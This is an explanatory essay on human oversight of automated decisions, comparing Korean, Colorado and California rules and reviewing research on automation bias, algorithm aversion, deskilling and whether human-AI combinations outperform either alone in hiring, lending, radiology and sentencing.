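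South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also uses the term "high-impact". Its list of high-impact uses includes energy, health care, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, and evaluations that significantly affect people's rights, such as hiring and loan screening. Businesses that provide high-impact AI must have people manage and supervise it, plan for risks, protect users and keep records of what they have done. They must also be able to explain results as far as technically feasible.

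Like the AI Act, the Korean act attaches duties to kinds of systems, but it is lighter. It has no counterpart to Article 14's list of abilities, and its administrative fines are capped at 30 million won, roughly €20,000, while the AI Act's can reach millions of euros. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. A company could probably meet the supervision duty by naming a supervisor and writing down a procedure. South Korea's data protection law, rather than its AI act, gives people the right to refuse a fully automated decision, and has done so in serious cases since 2024.

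Canada's directive on automated decisions in the federal government uses a score rather than a list to determine when a person must be involved.

### When the person affected objects

Most applicants never challenge a refusal, so offering human review on request takes much less work than reviewing every case. Unlike an ordinary overseer, the reviewer also hears from someone who knows the facts and can point out where the software may have gone wrong. But the right helps only people who know they were refused, know they can ask for a review, and have the energy to do so.

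The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* will soon regulate the use of software in decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. If software materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the software's role and the person's rights. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review". The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026. It replaces a broader 2024 law on "high-risk" AI systems that never took effect, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes.

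To "materially influence" a decision, an output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The law can therefore apply even if a person made the original decision. For example, it may cover a loan refusal by a bank officer who read a model's score, as well as a refusal made by a model alone.

The act defines meaningful human review in more detail than any of the laws above. The reviewer must

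- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training for the task
- have enough information to understand what the output is for, its limits, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it
- not "default to the system output".

The last of these is about what the reviewer does, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act lists only what the reviewer must be able to do. In Colorado, a reviewer who confirms every refusal without thinking has not carried out a meaningful review, whatever powers she has, though it may be hard to prove that she didn't think.

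However, organisations must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Suppose the supermarket chain from the earlier example operated in Colorado, and 180 of the 1,800 applicants whose applications went unread asked for a review. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take the recruiter 60 hours, one and a half times her working week. The chain might argue that this is more than is commercially reasonable for shelf-stacking jobs.

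The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would make it harder for an organisation to argue that human review wasn't commercially reasonable, because it would have to show this with specific evidence. Relevant factors include the harm, whether it is reversible, the cost and the organisation's size. The draft presumes that review is reasonable for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing.

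The same draft sets requirements for the reviewer that the statute leaves open. Whenever feasible, the reviewer must not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. Management may not steer her review and must protect her from retaliation. She may not use automated decision-making software in the review, and she must give reasons specific to the evidence. The organisation must answer within 45 days and record what material she had. The draft doesn't set a minimum time for reading a case.

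In one of its examples, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because its software predicts she is unlikely to pay. The software counted violations of her rental agreement but had no record of the investigation that cleared her of some of them. Running the software again would repeat the mistake, so the reviewer has to personally read the tenant's evidence.

In a contrasting example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off and confirms the refusal. Under the August draft, she need not examine the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires a reviewer to consider primary evidence and not default to the output. A lender could turn the example into a standard procedure, in which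 a technician confirms that the software is running and every refusal stands. A store card matters less than a home, but the statute accounts for that difference through commercial reasonableness, not by allowing a less thorough review.

The department issued a revised draft on 6 October, and businesses objected to how it treats decisions that agree with the software's output. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, says the draft presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. The organisation can rebut this presumption, for example by showing that the person independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A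 trained reviewer who reaches the software's conclusion for her own reasons still triggers it, and this will happen more often as the software improves.

Crenshaw is right that agreement by itself proves nothing. But somebody has to resolve the ambiguity, and only the organisation has the records of what its reviewer read. Losing the argument also has modest consequences, since the organisation then owes the applicant an explanation and perhaps a review. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's separate *Colorado ADMT Comments* propose asking whether the person has the practical ability and authority to override the output, "not whether they routinely do so". Companies could demonstrate this with documented procedures and training programmes. The Polish employment advisers' formal power to override would have counted strongly towards passing that test, even though they seldom had the time or support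 to use it.

AFSA (2026), a trade group for consumer lenders, objected that the earlier draft's grounds for rebuttal assumed a human decision-maker, while many credit decisions follow from fixed policy rules with no person involved. The October draft appears to meet part of this objection, because Crenshaw lists consistently applied hard cut-offs among the accepted grounds. Consumer groups, including EPIC, pressed for stronger rules at the 26 October hearing.

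The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists the same date as the deadline for final rules. As of early December 2026, the office doesn't appear to have adopted them.

Enforcement of the new act may start after the act takes effect. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act, and a court order in that case suspends enforcement. The legal news site LawFuel reports that the order also covers the new act and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. That request is due within 28 days of the final rules. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suspension was still in place in October. Since the new act gives individuals no right to sue, a refused applicant may at first have a right to review that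 nobody can enforce.

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology have the same start date, but adding a person has a very different effect. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the regulations apply only if a business uses software to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

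If all three parts are met, these rules don't apply to the software at all. The second part requires actual work, but a business could try to meet it with a training certificate and a screen that makes the recruiter tick "reviewed" before she rejects anyone. The regulations set no minimum time for the review. If the supermarket's recruiter rushed through every application in a week, the chain could at least argue that she had analysed them. Applications she never opens are a much clearer case of no human involvement.

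For decisions within the rules, a business must generally either let people opt out of the software in advance and use another process for them, or let them appeal afterwards to a person with authority to overturn the result. If the business offers only an appeal, the software's decision stands for everyone who doesn't appeal. One exception covers software that solely assesses someone's ability to do a job or a course, provided it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The supermarket's CV software might qualify, in which case applicants could neither opt out beforehand nor appeal a rejection under these rules.

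The regulations also don't cover most small firms. They apply only to a business that exceeds one of three thresholds: about $28 million in annual revenue, personal data on 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such data. Colorado's law has no size threshold, but a small firm there can cite its size when arguing that a review isn't commercially reasonable.

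### The laws side by side

| Trigger | Law | Duty | What counts as real involvement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decision | GDPR, Article 22 | Don't automate unless an exception applies; human intervention on request under the contract and consent exceptions | Authority and competence to change the result, with all relevant data (guidelines) | Applies since 2018; Commission proposed new wording in November 2025 |
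| Solely automated decision | UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Inform people and offer human intervention on request | "Meaningful"; extent of profiling is relevant | In force since February 2026 |
| Refusal on medical necessity | California SB 1120 | A clinician decides | Licence and competence in the clinical issue | In force since January 2025 |
| High-impact federal use | US memorandum M-25-21 | Oversight, and review or appeal where appropriate | "Suitable" oversight by trained staff | Issued April 2025; compliance due April 2026 |
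| High-impact system | South Korea's AI Basic Act | People manage and supervise the system | No detailed test in the act | In force since January 2026; grace period for fines |
| Objection to an adverse outcome | Colorado SB 26-189 | Human review, if commercially reasonable | Authority, evidence, training, information, no defaulting to the output | Takes effect 1 January 2027; court order suspends enforcement |
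| Opt-out or appeal, if no person was involved | California's automated decision-making rules | Another process, or appeal to a person | Understands the output, analyses it with other information, can change the decision | Take effect 1 January 2027 |

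## Why do people accept wrong machine advice and reject right advice?

Most of these laws assume that a trained person with the authority to overrule a machine will do so when the machine is wrong. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1990s, at first with simulated flight tasks, in which people often followed automated advice even when better information was on the screen. In later experiments, some people rejected good advice, and some followed advice mainly when it fit what they already believed.

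Automation bias is the tendency to take a machine's answer instead of looking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the standard definition, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice. Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant because it has mixed up her payment record with a namesake's, and the officer confirms the refusal even though the file shows two different dates of birth. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when fraud-detection software passes a forged payslip and so does the officer.

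Complacency is a failure to monitor the machine. An officer who no longer opens the files that the fraud software passes is complacent, even if none of that month's payslips were forged. Complacency easily leads to errors of omission, but it doesn't explain why an officer would read both dates of birth and still accept the model's output.

### The flight simulator experiments

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched four gauges and reported their position on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave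 a wrong instruction six times.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the six events that the aid missed | 59% | 97% |
| Followed the six wrong instructions | 65% | (none given) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 89 | 84 |

The students with the aid did better overall, so an airline might reasonably keep it. But they did much worse on the events it missed, which is where an overseer is supposed to help. They caught at most 59 percent of those events and 35 percent of the aid's wrong instructions.

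The students followed the aid even though they underrated it. On average, they thought it announced about 81 percent of events, when it really announced 94 percent, so blind faith doesn't explain these results. Students who made more errors tended to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map.

Skitka's next experiment tested whether a second person would help. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Half of each group saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Some students were told they could check the aid, some that they had to, and some were also told about automation bias and the two errors it causes.

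Adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did the word "Verify". Teaching people about the bias reduced errors of commission from an average of 3.84 out of six, under the ordinary instructions, to 2.59, but had no effect on errors of omission. The result for pairs is relevant to the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a face match, although the Act requires them to check separately, whereas Skitka's pairs shared one screen.

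Students earning course credit have little reason to care about an imaginary plane, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a bank or a hospital, though the bias itself seems to. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to then, reports complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. It concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias. This is compatible with Skitka's training result, in which the best-trained group still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions.

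*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* quotes a 2012 review of 74 papers in which Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt similarly called automation bias "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields".

### Experiments with radiologists, doctors and language models

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the product credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

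| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The suggestions did not come from a real AI system, and they were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, an error rate few hospitals would tolerate. Radiologists using a better product would see fewer errors, though they might also be less alert to them.

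*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in it had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

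The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. It may also understate how much a wrong answer misleads a doctor who reads it, because three of the six recommendations were sound even in the group with planted errors, and only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

The same pattern appears in office work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people extracted greenhouse gas figures from company reports with the help of AI suggestions. Their attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographic factors such as age did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions if they had a favourable view of AI, or if a correction took extra effort. A bank that requires officers to write a paragraph for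 every override, but lets them accept the AI's advice with one click, will therefore probably get fewer justified overrides.

Language models may make the problem worse, because they write so fluently that a wrong answer sounds as confident as a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### How an overseer stops checking

Several causes work together, and each makes the next one stronger. Consider an officer in her first months with the bank's model.

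The loan officer has too little attention to spare for checking the model. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with monitoring the machine. The officer also answers the phone, meets customers and chases missing documents, and she gets complaints if she neglects this work but none if she fails to check the model. Time pressure makes checking harder still. The supermarket's recruiter has 72 seconds for each application, which is enough to read a score but hardly enough to check someone's employment history.

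After checking the model's results for a few weeks and finding them right, she comes to trust the model, and each further check seems like wasted effort. Dratsch and colleagues imitated this in their experiment by making the first ten suggestions correct. They had no comparison group that began with errors, so the experiment doesn't show how much those ten suggestions contributed to the result.

The more accurate the model, the less often a check finds an error. Suppose a thorough check takes ten minutes and reveals any error. If the model is wrong in one file out of ten, the officer finds one mistake per 100 minutes of checking. If it is wrong in one out of a hundred, she finds one in almost 17 hours. A sensible person would begin to skim, although a wrong refusal is still just as bad for the applicant.

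The officer also starts to share responsibility with the machine. *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) compares this to the way people unconsciously leave work to their colleagues. The officer assumes the model has dealt with the figures, while its developers assume an officer will catch the strange cases. Skitka's students made more errors if they felt they could off-load responsibility, which fits this account, but the correlation can't show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

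Finally, the screen shows "refuse" before she has opened the file. She then reads the file already knowing the recommendation, and an unexplained gap in someone's employment looks like a reason to refuse. According to Kupfer and colleagues, the 2012 review of clinical software found that a recommendation's prominence on the screen affected automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues themselves gave some participants a single matching score for each job applicant and others three separate ratings. They expected the single score to discourage checking, but it had no clear effect on how deeply participants checked or whom they chose.

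Even an officer with plenty of time may be unable to tell a good output from a bad one. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by researchers in the field, notes that this becomes harder as systems improve. If the bank uses a model because it predicts default better than its officers do, an officer who disagrees with it can't easily tell which of them is wrong. She may, in good faith, reject a correct prediction or accept a wrong one.

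### Rejecting right advice

Algorithm aversion, a term Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced in 2015, is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. In their experiments, people made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a human forecaster. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who had made the same mistake.

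This seems to contradict automation bias, but the two can occur at different times. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people who had not recently seen an algorithm fail gave advice more weight when they believed it came from the algorithm than from a person. An officer might therefore trust the model too much while its errors stay hidden, and too little after one of its approvals ends in an embarrassing default. This is a plausible reading of separate experiments, but it won't fit everyone, since Skitka's students followed their aid even though they knew it made mistakes.

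Aversion raises the false override rate. Suppose the officer loses faith in the model that gets 900 results right and 100 wrong, and reverses about a tenth of its results at random. She corrects about 10 wrong results and makes about 90 right ones wrong. Aversion may sometimes do more damage than automation bias, which gets most of the attention in the debate on oversight and is the only psychological bias the AI Act names. In-Mind cites a 2024 paper by Gaube and colleagues whose title states that underreliance does more harm than overreliance in medical imaging.

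Selective adherence means following advice when it matches one's prior beliefs and discounting it when it doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made imaginary decisions about teachers' contracts using a prediction, which came from an algorithm for some and from a human expert for others.

In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow a prediction that agreed with a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. The source of the prediction, algorithm or expert, made no significant difference. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination because a scandal over the Dutch tax authority's treatment of families on childcare benefits had just made national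 news. That may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. There is also less evidence for selective adherence than for automation bias.

None of the three experiments found that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, which a bank would also see if a respected senior colleague made the recommendations. Either kind of deference would affect the applicant with the muddled payment record in the same way.

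Selective adherence is hard to detect from overall figures. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 50 people from the local majority and 50 immigrants, and the officer corrects 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. Her overall catch rate of 50 percent looks acceptable, but it is 80 percent for the majority and 20 percent for immigrants. The model treated the two groups alike, and her corrections made the process discriminatory. An auditor would see this only by calculating the catch rate for each group.

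### Do warnings help?

The AI Act addresses automation bias by requiring that overseers be made aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They object that this duty falls on the provider, because some causes of the bias are organisational and so lie with the deployer.

Kupfer and colleagues tested two kinds of warning on a task similar to the supermarket's. Ninety-three people, most of them psychology students, played personnel managers who used a dashboard to choose five out of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

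One group received basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all relevant information. A third group read about Article 22 of the GDPR and learned that they were responsible for the decision and would have to answer questions about their reasons.

The error warning led participants to check more. For the first job, those who received it visited an average of 15 of the most detailed pages, against 8 in the group with basic instructions. They also rated their own decisions higher (4.3 out of 5, against 3.7). But they didn't choose better applicants. They picked an average of 4.39 of the five best candidates for each job, while the group with basic instructions picked 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The notice about responsibility changed neither the checking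 nor the choices.

The experiment may have been too easy to show a benefit. Participants without a warning already chose more than four of the five best applicants, which left little room for improvement, and with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Across all participants, those who checked more chose better. Still, the warned participants became more confident in decisions that were no more accurate, which should worry anyone who relies on warnings.

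Kupfer and colleagues cite a possible reason why the responsibility notice failed. In earlier research, people performed better when they had to answer for how they reached a decision, but not when they had to answer only for the outcome. Kupfer and colleagues also cite studies in which people who had experienced a system's errors during training relied on it less afterwards, and suggest that experiencing errors works better than reading a warning.

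More specific warnings look more promising. In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Three of ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

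The light showed physicians which answers to doubt, which a general warning can't do. An officer who knows only that some of the model's 1,000 results are wrong has no reason to doubt one more than another. But the researchers calculated the rating from the judgments of three other language models, so some of the benefit may have come from this extra information. The physicians may also have relied on the light instead of ChatGPT. If all the models shared a misconception, the light would be green and the doctor would have even less reason to check.

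Awareness probably helps with wrong advice that an overseer is already looking at, as it did for Skitka's students, but there is much less reason to expect it to help with problems the machine never flags. A provider could meet the Act's requirement by putting a well-written paragraph in the manual, which might change very little.

### Losing the skill to disagree

An overseer can correct a machine only if she can still do the task without it. Laux and Ruschemeier quote the European Parliament's warning, made while EU lawmakers were preparing the AI Act, that people who rely on AI miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills.

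The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues. It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The study compared examinations performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. The malpractice insurer MedPro cites the study in *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, its guidance on automation bias.

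A fall of six points among experienced doctors treating real patients is serious, and with 1,443 examinations it is unlikely to be chance. But the study was observational and had no comparison clinics that went without AI over the same period, so a change in the patients, the workload or anything else at the clinics could explain part of the fall. The study also can't distinguish a loss of skill from a drop in effort. A doctor used to the highlighting may search less carefully on a day without it, and might recover quickly if the clinic removed the AI permanently.

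Researchers could deal with the first problem by randomly assigning clinics to introduce the AI now or a year later, and then testing all their doctors without it. Regular examinations after the AI is removed would help with the second, since a habit should fade faster than a lost skill returns. The study didn't cover trainees, who may never acquire the skill if they learn with the AI always switched on. In the mammogram experiment the least experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions most often, so a hospital that trained its doctors this way could end up with overseers who rarely catch the AI's mistakes.

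## Are decisions better when a person checks the algorithm?

A person who oversees an algorithm can correct its errors but can also add new ones. To measure the net effect, researchers have to compare decisions made on the same cases by people alone, by the algorithm alone, and by people who see the algorithm's output.

A study can easily mislead if it doesn't test people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people who saw the AI's answer 69 percent. Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but they were still four points less accurate than the AI alone. Without the AI-alone result, a booking site might hire reviewers to check the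 software's answers without realizing that this would lower accuracy.

Without the people-alone result, a reader would learn that people slightly worsened the AI's performance, but not how badly the site would do without the AI. A study that tested people and the AI only separately would miss any case where the combination does better than either alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues call it augmentation when a person with AI does better than a person alone. Synergy means doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The relevant comparison depends on what an organisation can change. California requires a clinician to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, so an insurer there can only choose whether to give the clinician software, and augmentation is the relevant test. A bank that already has a credit model and must add an overseer under the AI Act needs to know whether the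 model and overseer together do better than the model alone.

### What the meta-analyses found

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. MIT Sloan (2024) describes it as the first large meta-analysis on this question. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the numbers.

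Both use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| | 2024 analysis, mostly older kinds of AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
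| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, but only 171 for the second comparison |

In both analyses, AI helped people, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The analyses share few studies, so their agreement gives the finding some additional support.

The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because the higher of two measured scores is probably inflated a little by chance. This could explain part of the small average loss of 0.23, but not the difference Vaccaro and colleagues found when they split the 2024 results by whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46, but when the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54.

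In another experiment, the same researchers used the interface and participant pool from the hotel review experiment but asked people to identify birds in photographs.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, but people were much better at the bird task than at the other one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own. That would explain the pattern, but they did not test it.

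The kind of task also mattered. When people had to choose among fixed options, a person and an algorithm together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). They did slightly better when people had to create something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), but this gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Overseers in the legal sense mostly choose among fixed options, such as whether to approve or refuse, or whether to confirm or override.

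Showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the newer analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. People and AI together also did better when they handled different parts of the task than when both answered the same question. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these patterns don't establish causes, because experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

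Results vary so much around both averages that neither predicts what would happen at a particular bank. The 2026 analysis also used an automated pipeline that may have misread some papers, and its human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. It includes only peer-reviewed experiments, and peer review can take a year or more, so many of the models it covers are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

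### The experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals

The AI Act also expects overseers to protect people's fundamental rights, so the European Commission's research arm, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the results.

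They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. Each applicant did two tasks. One, which stood in for doing a job, was to add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, which stood in for repaying a loan, applicants received 100 units of play money, worth €4.30. The money tripled, and they chose how much of it, if any, to return to the lender.

The researchers then trained software to predict which applicants would do well. A "generic" version used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

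In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The professionals knew which version they had, and the researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. All the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

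| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. The generic AI turned a preference for women into a preference for men, even though its users had read a warning about it. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

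Gaudeul and colleagues found that 1,411 people choosing between two applicants followed a biased AI's advice 55 percent of the time. Someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would agree with it about half the time, so the researchers describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either of the AIs tested, but those with an AI earned no more than those without.

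A weak influence can change the overall outcome if it always pushes in the same direction. The generic AI changed few individual choices, but it consistently favoured men, which reversed the gender preference.

In the experiment, people who used the generic AI discriminated against women more than people who decided alone. The paper doesn't report how unequal the outcomes would have been if the AI had made every choice. The AI strongly favoured men, but people mostly disregarded it, so they probably reduced the effect of its bias. A bank that already uses such a model might discriminate less with these overseers than without them, but still more than if it had never bought the model.

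Several features of the experiment limit what it can show about real oversight. The stakes were a few euros, and the software was an ordinary statistical model trained on data from 528 people. The professionals were paid more for picking productive applicants, but not for being fair. They also saw the same six facts about each applicant that the generic AI used, so they had no knowledge of their own to contribute. The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards said their value lay in assessing a candidate's particular situation, which the experiment didn't let them do. They also said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

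### Radiologists with an algorithm better than most of them

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on overseers with knowledge of their own. The researchers hired 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists always saw the image, and for some cases they also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had never seen the clinical histories. The researchers scored everyone against the answers of a panel of five experienced specialists, so "accuracy" here means agreement with expert opinion.

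The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Giving them its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, but giving them the clinical history improved it by 4 percent.

When the radiologists saw the AI's estimate, the gap between their own estimates and the AI's shrank by about 18 percent. Their assessments did not improve on average, because gains in some cases were cancelled out by losses in others. The AI's help improved assessments when it rated a condition as very unlikely and made them worse when its estimate was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed the assessments of those who were already confident, correctly, that nothing was wrong.

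Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes that explain how seeing an AI's estimate made radiologists' decisions worse. The radiologists gave the estimate too little weight compared with their own impression. They also treated it as independent evidence, although the estimate and their impression came largely from the same image. Someone who reasoned correctly would not make worse decisions with extra information, because they could ignore it if it were useless.

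The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, would be easy to make at the bank. An officer worries when she reads that an applicant missed two payments last year, and worries more when she sees that the algorithm rates him as risky. But the rating is based on those same two payments, so she has counted them twice. According to the researchers' model, giving good advice too little weight only wastes some of its benefit, while double counting can make a correct judgment wrong.

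The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Combining its information with theirs in the best possible way would have raised that to 86 percent. So the radiologists did know something the AI didn't, but they couldn't combine it well with the AI's information.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to divide the cases, based on how the radiologists had behaved. Even if missing a condition is extremely harmful, their best policy has the AI decide about half of the cases alone. A radiologist decides most of the others without seeing the AI's estimate. Cases rarely go to a radiologist who can see the estimate, although most people have this arrangement in mind when they talk about human oversight of medical AI.

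The algorithm dates from 2019 and was trained on about 250,000 X-rays. A newer one might outperform more of the radiologists, and one that could read clinical histories would remove much of their advantage. Better training might also teach radiologists to properly combine the algorithm's evidence with their own, and then many more patients would benefit from having both assess their X-rays. The radiologists in the experiment had already received written instructions, a video and 50 worked examples, which is more preparation than many overseers get.

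### Judges who see a risk score

Judges have more reason than radiologists to depart from an algorithm, since their goals for the decision may differ from the one it was designed to serve. In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began showing judges a score estimating the risk that a person convicted of a nonviolent felony would reoffend. The state wanted to keep many low-risk offenders out of prison and jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines the results.

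The judges responded to the scores. Offenders who fell just on the low-risk side of the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those just on the other side, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the system recommended for diversion. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders didn't change, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

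One reason is that the judges were lenient with young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so being young raised a defendant's risk score, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Young defendants' probability of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older ones, and would have risen by 15 if the judges had followed every recommendation.

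If the only aim was to prevent crime, these overrides were errors, and an auditor would count them in the judges' false override rate. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old would call them correct. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for young defendants. Which result is better depends on values and can't be determined from accuracy alone.

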